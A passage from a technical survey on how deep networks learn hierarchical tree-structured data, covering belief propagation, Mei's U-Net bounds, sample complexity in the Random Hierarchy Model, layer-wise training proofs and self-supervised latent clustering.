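| Leaf | Noisy value | Denoised alone | Denoised with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| x₂ | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| x₃ | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| x₄ | −0.2 | −0.20 | 0.24 |

The noisy value of x₄ slightly favours −1, but the evidence from the other leaves outweighs it. Its sibling x₃ contributes the most, and x₁ and x₂ contribute less because their evidence passes through A, the root and B.

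### How much the leaves reveal

Belief propagation gives the exact probability of each class, but that probability may be close to one half. Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data*, study binary trees of the same kind, in which every edge flips the value with probability ε. Each extra level doubles the number of leaves and multiplies the correlation between a leaf and the root by 1 − 2ε. In very deep trees, the leaves say something about the root only if

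2(1 − 2ε)² > 1,

which means that ε is below about 0.146. The example has ε = 0.2, so its leaves would become useless in a deeper tree. With ten levels and 1,024 noiseless leaves, the average sum of the leaves lies only 0.13 standard deviations from zero.

A majority vote of the leaves fails at the same threshold as belief propagation and is nearly as accurate below ε = 0.146. This vote is a linear classifier, so the hierarchy gives a deep network little advantage on this tree.

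With larger alphabets, belief propagation can succeed where counting symbols fails. In Mossel's model, a child copies its parent's symbol with probability λ and otherwise draws one of q symbols at random. If each node has m children, the symbol counts at the leaves are informative about the root of a deep tree only if mλ² > 1. If q is large enough, belief propagation still works when mλ is only somewhat above 1. For example, with m = 2 and λ = 0.6, mλ² is 0.72 and mλ is 1.2. Symbol counts are then practically uncorrelated with the root, but for large q, processing the leaves level by level can recover it with good probability.

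Mossel uses this gap to separate "deep" from "shallow" learning. Each leaf is a separate object, such as a species, with a long sequence of letters, and the learner has labels for only some of the leaves. An efficient algorithm reconstructs the tree and labels the other leaves correctly if the sequences are long enough and the known labels are well spread. When mλ² < 1, an algorithm that has only low-order statistics of the labelled data does little better than guessing, even if it has all the unlabelled data. The theorem limits the statistics an algorithm may use, not the number of layers in a network. Mossel left open whether a network of polynomial size needs about as many layers as the tree has levels.

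### How a network copies the algorithm

Mei (2025), in *U-Nets as Belief Propagation*, builds networks that carry out the two passes. They work with logarithms, which turn the products into sums. Each node has a list h of S numbers, the logarithms of its B values, and the message to its parent is

f(h)_s = log Σ_a p(a | s) · e^(h_a).

A small ReLU network with two hidden layers can approximate f, using one layer for the exponentials and the other for the logarithm. Nodes at the same level and in the same position among their siblings use the same f, so they can share weights, as in a convolutional layer. Adding up the children's messages is a pooling step. The network then subtracts the largest entry of h from every entry, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. After L rounds, exponentiating the root's list and rescaling it to sum to 1 gives the class probabilities.

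Denoising also requires the network to carry out the downward pass. A U-Net, a common architecture for image diffusion models, has an encoder that shrinks the image step by step and a decoder that enlarges it again. Skip connections copy each encoder layer's output to the decoder layer of the same resolution. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) had already noted that this layout resembles the two passes of belief propagation.

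In the example, the decoder starts from the root's log-odds, 1.543. To update B, it subtracts B's upward message, 0.497, and applies the message function to the remaining 1.046, which gives 0.593. It then adds B's own evidence, 0.861, and gets 1.454, the logarithm of 4.28. The encoder computes both 0.497 and 0.861, so the decoder needs the skip connections to get them. Without them it would have to restore every pixel from the S numbers at the root.

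In Mei's layers, message networks process each node separately and the pooling step combines the results, whereas an ordinary convolution combines neighbouring pixels in a weighted sum.

### Mei's theorems

The theorems assume that siblings are independent given their parent's value, and that the transition functions lie between 1/K and K for some constant K. Only the ratios between the functions' values matter, so K = 2 covers the example, in which copying is four times as likely as flipping.

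Under these assumptions, a convolutional network can compute log-probabilities within δ of the true ones, for every input and class, if its message networks have on the order of S²K²d·3^L/δ units per hidden layer. A U-Net with on the order of S³K²d·18^L/δ units gets every denoised leaf within δ of its true average. The factor d·3^L comes from accumulated errors. Adding the messages of m children also adds their errors, and subtracting the largest entry can double them, so Mei allows the error to grow by a factor of 2m + 1 per level. The product of these factors over all levels is at most d·3^L.

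Mei then bounds the error of a network trained on n examples. For classification, the error is the average squared difference between the learned and true class probabilities, summed over the classes. Let D be the number of units per hidden layer and M the sum of the numbers of children over the L levels, which is Lm if every node has m children. If D is at least S²K²d·3^L, the error is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

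S⁴K⁴d²·9^L/D² + D·√(LM/n).

The first term is the approximation error and the second the estimation error. The U-Net's bound has the form

S⁶K⁴d²·324^L/D² + S²·D·√(LM/n),

where the error is the average squared difference per leaf. The table gives the width and the number of examples that bring the error down to e. The last two rows apply the formulas to the picture model with K = 2 and e = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

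| | Classification | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Units per hidden layer | S²K²d·3^L·e^(−1/2) | S³K²d·18^L·e^(−1/2) |
| Examples | LM·S⁴K⁴d²·9^L·e^(−3) | LM·S¹⁰K⁴d²·324^L·e^(−3) |
| Units, picture model | 4 × 10^7 | 6 × 10^11 |
| Examples, picture model | 2 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^30 |

For S = 2, fixed K and at least three children per node, Mei's bounds simplify to at most about d⁴ examples for classification and d⁸ for denoising, ignoring the factors for the error, L and m. Both bounds are polynomial in d, so they avoid the curse of dimensionality. Mei describes the denoising bound as the first polynomial bound for U-Nets on a hierarchical model.

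The bounds are still far too large to estimate how much data a network needs. For the tree with four leaves, the classification formula gives about 3 × 10^12 examples, although there are only 16 possible noiseless inputs. The bound for finite families can also be applied to the picture model by counting bits. If each of the 80 transition probabilities has 32 bits, about 360,000 examples are enough to keep the average gap between empirical and true risk below 0.05, for a loss between 0 and 1. This assumes a learner with unlimited computing time that fits the probabilities directly.

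Part of the excess comes from how Mei's proof treats errors. It requires each message network to be d·3^L, or about 249,000, times as accurate as the output. In the picture model with a flip probability of 0.2, each edge passes on at most 0.6 of an error in the log-odds. With four children per node, an error then grows by a factor of at most 2.4 per level instead of 9, so message networks about 225 times as accurate as the output would be enough. Mei expects that extra assumptions or a more careful analysis could improve the bounds.

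### Whether training finds the messages

The results on network size show only that good weights exist. The bounds on the number of examples assume that training returns the network with the smallest squared error on the sample, among all networks of the given width whose weight matrices have norms below a fixed limit. Mei's analysis does not cover gradient descent.

The omission matters because training can fail to learn a tree even when belief propagation on it is easy. Suppose every variable is 1 or −1 and each parent equals the product of its two children. The root is then a parity of all the leaves, and *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) uses the known hardness of parities to argue that no gradient-based algorithm can learn such a class of functions in general. Mei's first assumption, that siblings are independent given their parent, excludes this tree because the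 parent and one child determine the other child. But even under that assumption, the correlation between leaves and root can be very weak, and Mei's bounds do not depend on its strength.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz avoid training all the layers at once. Their algorithm starts at the pixels and repeats three steps:

1. It groups patches that look alike and replaces each patch with a code for its group.
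2. It trains a small network with two linear layers to predict the label from these codes.
3. It discards the second layer, keeps the first, and uses the output as the picture for the next round.

The second step works because the gradient for a patch depends only on where the patch's hidden category tends to appear in pictures with each label. If grass usually appears at the bottom of pictures with a positive label, every patch that "grass" can generate shares this pattern. The network therefore moves these patches towards the same output, even if they look different, and the next round groups them together.

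Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove, under strong assumptions, that the final classifier reaches any desired accuracy with high probability. Different categories must generate disjoint sets of patches of equal size, and the average position patterns of the categories must be linearly independent. The proof also uses gradients computed on the whole distribution instead of on a sample. They concede that these assumptions do not hold for real images.

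They also tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 photographs. With two rounds and a three-layer classifier on top, it classified 73.4 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 75.9 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network trained all at once. When they replaced the trained layer in the second step with a random one, accuracy fell to 58.6 per cent. Training on labels therefore found useful groups of patches in real images, though the experiment doesn't show that these groups correspond to hidden variables of a tree.

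Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that gradient descent can train a deep convolutional network one layer at a time on a related family of trees, using a number of examples and steps polynomial in the input length. Their proof requires the label to correlate with the lower levels of the tree, and in the product tree it does not.

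### Known trees, loops and impossible transitions

Mei's network has the tree built into it. Its pooling layers combine exactly the groups of leaves that share a parent, and it has as many layers as the tree has levels. Ren and colleagues also assume that the number of children per node is known. In language, the tree changes from sentence to sentence, and the learner has to infer it along with the hidden variables. The classical method for this case, the inside–outside algorithm, sums over all possible trees in time that grows with the cube of the sentence length. Mossel's algorithm estimates the tree from data, but this is possible because every leaf has a long sequence of letters to compare with the others.

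A fixed tree also fits images badly at the boundaries between its subtrees, because the correlation between adjacent pixels in photographs doesn't drop at fixed positions. In the picture model, two adjacent pixels on either side of the vertical midline have only the root as a common ancestor. With a flip probability of 0.2, their correlation is 0.6^10, or about 0.006, while two adjacent pixels with the same parent have a correlation of 0.36.

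One remedy is to link neighbouring nodes directly, but this creates loops in the graph. A message can then travel around a loop back to its origin, where the algorithm treats it as new evidence. According to *Gaussian Belief Propagation Network for Depth Completion* (2026), belief propagation is not guaranteed to converge on general graphs, although people have used it successfully on many graphs with loops. *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs* (2026) makes inference exact by processing a whole neighbourhood of nodes at once, as long as the neighbourhoods are large enough to contain the loops. With longer loops, the method is approximate and may not converge. Mei's proof relies on exact inference, so it does not extend to such graphs.

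The lower limit of 1/K on transitions excludes hard rules. Gaitonde and colleagues discuss a colouring process in which each child takes a random colour that differs from its parent's. No finite K works here because a child has zero probability of matching its parent. Belief propagation remains exact, but the logarithms in the messages can become infinite, and Mei's small networks cannot approximate them. Rare transitions cause a milder version of the same problem. If an edge flips with probability 0.01, K has to be about 10, and the bound on the number of examples is about 600 times as large as for a flip probability of 0.2. Yet the leaves of such a tree reveal more about the root, so the bound grows more because of the method of proof than because of the difficulty of the task.

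Mei also assumes that the leaves take discrete values and defers continuous data to future work. The theorems show that a U-Net can carry out belief propagation, but not that trained U-Nets do so. Mei suggests using interpretability methods to check whether the layers of existing image generators compute the messages that the construction assigns to them.

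## How many labelled examples a hierarchical task needs

It is easiest to study whether training finds the hidden variables of a tree, and how many examples it needs, on synthetic data with known rules. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM) for this purpose, a family of classification tasks in which random rules expand a class label, level by level, into a sequence of symbols.

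### A grammar with random rules

An RHM task has n_c classes, L levels and a vocabulary of v symbols at each level. To produce an example, one picks a class at random and replaces it with a group of s symbols, then replaces each of those with a group of s symbols from the next vocabulary, and so on. After L rounds the sequence has d = s^L symbols, which form the network's input. Every class and every hidden symbol has m equally likely replacement rules, which Cagnetta and colleagues draw at random once per task and then keep fixed. Groups that can come from the same symbol are synonyms.

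Take two classes, three symbols per level, groups of two, three rules per symbol and two levels. The rules might be:

- Class 1 becomes ab, ac or ba, and class 2 becomes bc, cb or cc.
- The symbol a becomes xx, xy or yz.
- The symbol b becomes xz, yx or zz.
- The symbol c becomes yy, zx or zy.

Class 1 can become ac, then a can become xy and c can become zx, which gives the input xyzx. Each class has 27 possible inputs.

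In every RHM, a group has only one possible parent, so anyone who knows the rules can recover the class exactly by looking up the parent of each group, level by level. Having only one parent per group also limits m to at most v^(s−1), because the v symbols must share v^s different groups. Unlike in Mei's trees, siblings are dependent even when their parent is known, because a single rule determines the whole group. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies a wider family of grammars, in which some rules are more common than others.

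Exact lookup leaves no noisy evidence for belief propagation to handle, so the only difficulty is finding the rules. The training examples include the inputs and classes but not the intermediate symbols.

### Why the usual escapes do not apply

Cagnetta and colleagues designed the task to lack the properties that most theories use to explain how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality. If m has its largest value, v^(s−1), and there are as many classes as symbols, the grammar produces every possible sequence of d symbols, so the data do not lie on a low-dimensional surface that a network could exploit.

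The target is not smooth either, because changing a single symbol can change the class, however long the input is. In the small grammar, xyxz stands for ab and belongs to class 1, but changing the first x to y gives yyxz, which stands for cb and belongs to class 2. The class also depends on all d inputs, so a learner can't reduce the problem to a few directions.

The remaining structure is composition, since L rounds of table lookups, each with only s arguments, determine the class. Most theorems on compositional functions assume that training finds the best network, and the RHM can be used to test that assumption experimentally.

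### What the experiments found

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks with stochastic gradient descent until the training loss fell to 0.001, and averaged each result over ten random grammars and initialisations. All training inputs were distinct. The networks were wide enough that adding units did not improve them, and the scaling of their last layer ensured that the hidden units changed during training.

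The table gives their results, where P_max = n_c·m^((d−1)/(s−1)) is the number of all possible inputs.

| Network | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, fully connected | A fixed fraction of P_max |
| Deep convolutional, matched to the tree | About n_c·m^L |
| Deep fully connected | About n_c·m^L·s^L |
| Deep convolutional, kernel regime | Error stays high even near P_max |

The convolutional networks had L hidden layers, each processing separate groups of s positions, so the shape of the tree was built into them. Cagnetta and colleagues counted a task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error of random guessing. The number of examples needed to learn a task followed n_c·m^L for different depths, vocabularies and numbers of synonyms. In one series with v = 256, m = 23 and L = 2, they varied only the number of classes n_c, and the number of examples needed grew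 in proportion to it. The vocabulary size v had no effect of its own.

Deep fully connected networks have no built-in information about which symbols belong together. They needed about s^L = d times as many examples as the convolutional networks, but the number needed was still polynomial in d. Their results were roughly the same with L layers as with six.

Cagnetta and colleagues computed the infinitely wide limit of the matched convolutional network in the kernel regime. With few examples, it did as well as the network that learned features, because its fixed features can also detect links between single groups and the class. But it could not build new features on top of those, and its error stayed well above zero even when the training set contained nearly all possible inputs. So an architecture that matches the tree is not enough by itself.

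The evidence against shallow networks is weaker than the evidence for deep ones. Cagnetta and colleagues tested one-hidden-layer networks on grammars with L = s = 2, whose inputs are only four symbols long. With v = n_c = m, the number of examples needed grew like v⁴ for shallow networks and v³ for deep ones. The gap becomes exponential only if the shallow requirement stays proportional to P_max in deeper grammars. It would then grow like v⁸ for L = 3 and v¹⁶ for L = 4, compared with v⁴ and v⁵ for deep networks. This is plausible, but Ren and colleagues still describe the separation between deep and shallow networks on the RHM as a conjecture, and prove only the part about deep networks.

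### A grammar with 243 inputs

Consider a grammar with v = n_c = 32, m = 8, s = 3 and L = 5. The input has 3⁵ = 243 symbols. Every input contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 choices among eight rules, so the number of possible inputs is

32 × 8^121 ≈ 6 × 10^110.

A shallow network that needed any noticeable fraction of these could never learn the task. The formula for deep networks gives

n_c·m^L = 32 × 8⁵ = 1,048,576 examples.

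A sixth level would raise the number of inputs to 729 and the number of possible sequences to about 10^330, but the number of examples needed would rise only eightfold, to 8.4 million.

In general, L = ln d/ln s, so m^L = d^(ln m/ln s). The number of labelled examples needed is therefore polynomial in the number of inputs, d, with an exponent that depends on m. In the table, m varies and the rest of the grammar stays fixed.

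| Rules per symbol, m | Exponent of d | Possible inputs | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 9 × 10^37 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 2 × 10^74 | 33,000 |
| 8 | 1.89 | 6 × 10^110 | 1,050,000 |
| 32 | 3.15 | 4 × 10^183 | 1.1 × 10^9 |
| 1,024 | 6.31 | 6 × 10^365 | 3.6 × 10^16 |

In the last row, every sequence is possible. The number of examples needed is still polynomial in d, but no one could collect that many. A hierarchy makes a task feasible only if each symbol has a moderate number of synonyms. These figures are extrapolations, because the formula describes the trend for large m and the experiments used groups of two symbols.

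The same grammar shows how far the number of examples exceeds what the information in the sample requires. A network that solves the task exists. If each position has 32 inputs, with a 1 marking the symbol there and 0s elsewhere, the ReLU unit max(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, 0) is 1 when three particular symbols occupy a group and 0 otherwise. Adding up the units for the eight synonyms of a hidden symbol gives a marker for that symbol, which the next layer can use in the same way. With weights shared across positions, this takes 8 × 32 = 256 different units per level and 1,280 in total.

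Choosing among grammars also takes little information. Each of the 1,280 rules contains three symbols out of 32, which take 15 bits to specify, so there are at most 2^19,200 grammars. A grammar that gives the wrong class for more than a tenth of the inputs fits n random examples with probability at most 0.9^n. After about 127,000 examples, the expected number of such grammars that fit them all is below one millionth. So a learner with unlimited computing time would need at most an eighth of the examples that the formula predicts for gradient descent.

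### How synonyms become visible

In the mechanism that Cagnetta and colleagues propose, a learner first counts how often each initial pair of symbols appears in each class. In the small grammar, inputs that begin with xx, xy or yz always belong to class 1, because all three pairs come from a, and only class 1 can start with a. Inputs that begin with yy, zx or zy always belong to class 2. An initial xz, yx or zz gives no information about the class, because b is the first symbol equally often in both. The learner can use these counts to sort the nine pairs into three sets of synonyms without knowing that a, b and c exist. Replacing each pair with a code for its set halves the length of the input, and the learner can then repeat the procedure on the shorter sequence.

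This works in general because, once the hidden symbol is fixed, the choice among its m groups is independent of the class. All m synonyms therefore have the same class probabilities, while groups from different symbols almost always have different ones because the rules are random.

The differences are small in a deep grammar. In the grammar with 243 inputs, the path from a class to the first group of the input involves five choices among eight rules, so there are 8⁵ = 32,768 equally likely paths. They end in 256 different groups, an average of 128 paths per group. If the paths ended in random places independently of one another, this number would vary between classes by about √128, or 9 per cent. The signal from the first group is therefore a shift of about 0.3 percentage points in the probability of a class, which is 1/32, or 3.1 per cent, before the learner sees the group.

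With P training examples, a particular group appears at the start of inputs from a particular class about P/(32 × 256) times. With 100,000 examples that is 12 times, and a count of 12 has a random error of about 29 per cent, which hides a signal of 9 per cent. With 1,048,576 examples the count is 128 and its error is 9 per cent, the same size as the signal. In general, the relative size of the signal is √(mv/m^L) and that of the noise is √(n_c·mv/P), so they are equal when

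P = n_c·m^L.

This is the number of examples the deep networks needed in the experiments. The vocabulary size cancels, which explains why it had no effect. Treating the paths as independent is a simplification, but Cagnetta and colleagues get the same result from the full calculation for random rules.

Gradient descent does this counting automatically. Cagnetta and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer that sees only the first group of the input. After one step, the response of a hidden unit to the group μ has changed by an amount proportional to

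Σ_α a_α·[N(μ, α) − N(μ)/n_c]/P.

Here N(μ, α) is the number of training examples of class α that begin with μ, N(μ) is the number from all classes, and a_α is the unit's output weight for class α. The response depends on the data only through the group's class counts. As P grows, synonyms have nearly the same class counts relative to their share of the data, so they get nearly the same response. Using all positions at once, as a convolutional layer does, doesn't lower the number of examples needed, because averaging over positions shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

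Explicit clustering lowers the number of examples needed. A method that compares two groups across all n_c class frequencies adds up n_c small differences, while the random fluctuations grow only like √n_c. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that this takes √n_c·m^L examples, or about 185,000 in the grammar with 243 inputs. They derived the estimate for grammars that produce every sequence. In their experiments with L = 3, a layer-by-layer algorithm that alternated gradient steps with clustering followed the estimate. They leave open whether ordinary training of all layers together can do equally well.

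### Synonymic sensitivity

To check that trained networks treat synonyms alike, Cagnetta and colleagues compared each layer's activations before and after exchanging them. Let f_k(x) be the activations of layer k on input x, and let x′ be the same input with every level-l group replaced by a random synonym. The synonymic sensitivity is

S = average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖² / average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²,

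where y is an unrelated input. A value of 1 means that exchanging synonyms changes the layer as much as replacing the entire input, and a value of 0 means that the layer ignores the exchange.

The second layer's sensitivity to exchanges of the lowest-level synonyms fell from high to low as the training set grew. Dividing the number of examples by n_c·m^L made the curves for grammars with different L and v coincide. The networks therefore stopped distinguishing synonyms at the sample size where their test error fell.

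In a grammar with L = 3, s = 2 and v = n_c = m = 8, this happened at around 8⁴ = 4,096 examples, out of 16.8 million possible inputs. Synonyms at all levels became interchangeable at about the same sample size, rather than one layer after another. Exchanges at level l stopped affecting the activations from layer l + 1 onwards. The extra layer is necessary because a single linear combination of the inputs generally can't give the same value to all the synonyms of every symbol. The estimated intrinsic dimension of the activations also fell from layer to layer, as expected if each layer discards the choice among synonyms.

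These measurements show that learning the task and ignoring synonyms occur together. Stronger evidence that correlations cause both comes from grammars without correlations, described below.

### Proofs that gradient descent can climb a hierarchy

Experiments on small grammars can't establish how the number of labelled examples needed grows in general. Three recent theorems establish this growth for particular families of targets. All three cover networks trained one layer at a time, which turns a hard non-convex problem into a sequence of easier ones, but they differ in where the lower layers get their signal.

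| | Dandi and colleagues | Daniely | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Independent Gaussian numbers | Numbers between −1 and 1 | Symbols from an RHM |
| Training labels | Final output only | All labels at every level | Class only |
| Hierarchy proved | Two stages of features | Any number of levels | L levels |
| Examples | d^(1+ε) + d^(kε) | Polynomial in d and the number of labels | About m^L |

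Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth in Learning High-Dimensional Hierarchical Targets*, extend the multi-index models. Here the number of hidden directions is r = d^ε, with ε between 0 and 1, so it grows with d. The target applies a polynomial p of degree k to each projection, adds the results and applies a final function g:

f(x) = g(h), with h = Σᵢ aᵢ·p(wᵢ·x)/√r.

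A three-layer network can learn the task in three steps, as the effective dimension falls from d to r to 1. It first finds the r directions, which takes about d^(1+ε) examples, roughly the number of unknown coordinates. It then learns h, a polynomial of degree k in only r variables, from about r^k = d^(kε) examples. Finally, it fits g, a function of one number, from very few examples.

For d = 10,000, r = 100 and k = 3, both large steps take about a million examples, ignoring constants. If g is tanh and p is the sum of the Hermite polynomials of degrees 2 and 3, a kernel method needs about 10^8 examples to fit even the quadratic part of the target and 10^12 to fit the cubic part. A network with one hidden layer also finds the directions with a million examples and can then fit a cubic approximation of f in the 100 projections. But it cannot represent h as a single feature, so it needs about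 10^12 examples to fit the next terms, which have degree six.

The proof covers a special training schedule. Gradient steps on fresh batches train the first layer, with each unit's weights kept at length 1. One large step, rescaled by the correlations between the features, trains the second layer, and a regularised linear fit sets the output weights. The final function must correlate with h, and the polynomial must correlate with the second Hermite polynomial, so that the early layers get a signal. The proof also requires all the aᵢ to be equal and g to have no correlation with Hermite polynomials of degrees 2 to k. Tanh fails this last condition for k = 3, but Dandi and colleagues call the condition purely technical. Simulations in *The Computational Advantage of Depth* support this view, since a three-layer network trained on a similar tanh target reached a lower error than any two-layer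 network could. For deeper hierarchies, the theorem only shows that one layer can be learned if the layers below it are already perfect.

Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proves a result for any depth, but assumes much richer training data. Each example comes with n yes-or-no labels, such as whether an image contains a curve, a wheel or a car. The simplest labels are polynomial thresholds of the input, meaning that a polynomial of low degree K is positive when the answer is yes and negative when it is no. Each higher label is a polynomial threshold of labels at the level below, which covers any label that depends on at most K of them. The learner sees every label of every example but doesn't know which labels belong to which level.

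The network is residual, meaning that each block adds a correction to its input. Each block has fixed random hidden units, and training adjusts only its output weights, one block at a time. These weights start at zero, so untrained blocks pass their input on unchanged. Random units can approximate polynomials of low degree, so the first block learns the simplest labels. Its outputs have the right signs but may be far from 1 and −1, and the next level's labels, which are simple functions of the signs, may not be simple functions of these outputs. Further blocks push the outputs towards the right values so that the next level becomes learnable. A hierarchy of r levels therefore needs many more than r blocks.

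For fixed K, the number of examples is polynomial in the input dimension and the number of labels. But with 100 labels, K = 2 and the most favourable values of the other constants, the explicit bound exceeds 10^23 even without the factor for the number of blocks, so the theorem establishes polynomial growth but not a practical sample size. The class of targets is very large, though. Daniely shows that it contains a hierarchy for every circuit of polynomial size, including circuits far deeper than the RHM, whose depth grows only like log d. It even covers cryptographic functions, because the intermediate labels reveal the steps of the computation.

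Daniely suggests that people supply these labels when they annotate images or write text, and models this with a teacher whose brain is a circuit. Each extra label is a majority vote of k randomly chosen gates at one level, with random signs. A little more than k²·d·log N such labels per level are enough to create a learnable hierarchy, where d is the number of gates per level and N the number of possible inputs. With 100 gates per level, votes of three gates and 2^100 possible inputs, that is about 62,000 labels per level, ignoring constants and further logarithms. Daniely concedes that real training examples usually carry only one of their correct labels.

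Ren and colleagues prove their theorem for the RHM itself, using no labels except the class. Their convolutional network has one layer per level and is given the group size s. Training starts with the bottom layer, which learns to predict the class from the first group of the input alone, by a regularised linear fit on random cosine and sine features of that group. The best prediction is the list of class probabilities given the group, which is the same for synonyms. The layer's output, rescaled to sum to 1, therefore works as a code for the hidden symbol, even though that symbol is never labelled.

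The next stage repeats the procedure one level up, using these codes as its input symbols. The codes of two synonyms differ slightly because of sampling error. The random features remove most of this difference, since they map nearby codes to almost the same vector and codes that are further apart to almost perpendicular ones. The accuracy required at each level depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required at the level above, so errors do not build up as they can in long compositions.

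The proof also depends on a property of the grammar. Once the symbol that generated a group is known, the particular symbols in the group are independent of the class. Fitting the class from a group therefore teaches a lower layer only which symbol generated the group.

The stage for level l needs a number of examples proportional to m^l. The bottom level, where l = L, dominates the total, which matches the m^L in the experimental law. The other factors are polynomials in m, v, s, L and some constants of the grammar. If m and v grow like log d, these factors are small compared with m^L for very large d, but not at realistic sizes. For the grammar with 243 inputs and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the theorem's formula gives about 3 × 10^12 examples even with all the unspecified constants set to 1, whereas the experimental law gives a million.

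The proof assumes that no possible group is much rarer than the others, and that any two groups that are not synonyms have class probabilities that differ by at least a constant times m^(−l/2). Ren and colleagues prove that random rules satisfy both assumptions with high probability if each symbol is equally common in the first position. A grammar designed by an adversary might not satisfy them.

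### When groups carry no information about the class

Training uses correlations that come from choosing the rules at random, and other rules can remove them entirely. Suppose the symbols at each level are the numbers from 0 to v − 1, and the parent of a group is the sum of its members modulo v. The class is then the sum of all d inputs modulo v. If even one input is unknown, all v classes remain equally likely. Every group therefore has the same class probabilities, so counting can't distinguish synonyms from other groups at any sample size.

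With v = 2, this is the parity of the whole input. Cagnetta and colleagues generalised it by drawing only rules that make every group, at every level and position, equally common in all classes. They trained the matched deep convolutional networks on such grammars with L = 2 and L = 3. The test error stayed close to random guessing, particularly for v > 2, even when the training set contained more than 90% of all possible inputs.

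The tree is as regular as before, and the 1,280-unit construction would still work with suitable weights. The counting argument for a learner with unlimited time also holds, because it doesn't depend on correlations. Only the correlations that gradient descent uses to find the solution are missing. The theorem of Ren and colleagues requires a difference between class probabilities, which is zero here, so its guarantee no longer applies. Dandi and colleagues give an analogous counterexample for Gaussian inputs, the sign of a product h₁h₂h₃ of three hidden features, none of which correlates with the output by itself. Daniely's theorem still covers parity, because each hidden symbol is the parity of two symbols below it and the training data include all the hidden symbols as labels.

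Each extra level in the RHM divides the correlation signal by √m. The number of examples needed grows with the square of this loss, so it rises by a factor of m per level. *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (2025) proves a related effect outside the RHM. It shows that compositions of non-linear functions on separate, independent inputs are noise sensitive, which means that small random changes to the input tend to scramble the output. It also derives lower bounds for algorithms that use only averages, when the labels need not fit the hierarchy exactly.

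*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* proves that gradient descent, applied layer by layer, learns a tree of logic gates if every gate correlates with the final label. By contrast, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) shows that training with noise or limited memory fails on random parities as soon as the number of relevant inputs grows with d. The paper suggests that typical labels for images and sounds differ from random parities because they correlate with one another and with functions that a randomly initialised network is reasonably likely to compute.

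## Learning the hierarchy without labels and using it for prediction

A deep network needs about n_c·m^L labelled examples to classify strings from the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), because it can learn which groups of symbols are synonyms only from the class labels. Unlabelled text and pictures are far more plentiful than labelled ones, so most large models first train on an objective made from the data themselves, such as filling in a missing word. This is called self-supervised learning, or pre-training if another task follows. It can work on the RHM because synonyms also have the same statistical relation to the rest of the string, so a network can identify them from the other symbols instead of the class.

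### Predicting missing symbols

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, study a simple objective of this kind, predicting the last symbol of an RHM string from all the others. Their grammars have v symbols at every level, including the top.

The last symbol correlates most strongly with the other members of its own group, less with symbols that share only its grandparent, and so on. Each further level weakens the correlation by a factor of m. Sampling noise hides the weaker correlations, so a small sample reveals only those between nearby symbols. Counting levels upwards from the input, Cagnetta and Wyart find that detecting a correlation between two symbols whose nearest common ancestor is at level k takes about

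v·m^(2k−1)

examples. This is the number of equally likely ways in which the grammar can produce the two symbols. There are v values for the ancestor, m rules for expanding it, and m² choices at each of the k − 1 levels below, where the two branches choose separately. The supervised count has the same form, with n_c classes and then L choices among m rules.

In a grammar with L = 3, s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8, the last symbol can take 32 values. By Cagnetta and Wyart's formula, a learner who knows the rules and the preceding symbol can narrow these to 8.7 on average. With the three preceding symbols the average is 3.1, and with all seven it is 1.7. When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on such grammars, the test loss fell in steps as the training set grew, and limiting the number of preceding symbols the network received removed the later steps.

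A network can do better than comparing visible symbols with one another. Once it has sorted the visible groups into synonyms, it can use the hidden symbols above them as context. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, give the resulting count. To learn the hidden symbols at level l, the network relates a group of symbols from level l − 1 to a visible symbol under a sibling of the group's parent. The common ancestor has v values and m rules, the parent has m rules, and l further rules lead from the sibling down to the visible symbol. The number of examples is therefore about

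v·m^(l+2).

The network learns the lowest hidden symbols first. Learning the highest ones below the root, at level L − 1, requires v·m^(L+1) examples. Korchinski and colleagues report that earlier experiments showed this scaling both for networks that predict masked symbols and for diffusion models.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues found some evidence of what such a network computes. They trained a transformer with four attention layers to fill in masked symbols on trees with four levels. On average, attention between positions mirrored the tree, and the order of the layers matched the steps of belief propagation.

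### Predicting hidden symbols

The factor m^l comes from the long path down to a visible symbol. Korchinski and colleagues remove it by predicting hidden symbols instead, as soon as the learner has reconstructed them. Their algorithm, iterative latent clustering, repeats four steps:

1. For every group that occurs in the data, it estimates how often each symbol appears at a fixed place in a neighbouring group, one whose parent is a sibling of the group's own parent. This list of frequencies is the group's context vector.
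2. It clusters the groups by their context vectors into v clusters.
3. It replaces each group with the name of its cluster, which shortens the string by a factor of s.
4. It treats the cluster names as the new symbols and starts again.

The small grammar used earlier to show how class counts reveal synonyms also works as an example here. Its two classes produce the hidden pairs ab, ac, ba, bc, cb and cc equally often. The table shows how the second symbol of the input depends on the last two.

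| Last two symbols | Their hidden symbol | Second symbol is x | Second symbol is y | Second symbol is z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xx, xy or yz | a | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| xz, yx or zz | b | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| yy, zx or zy | c | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

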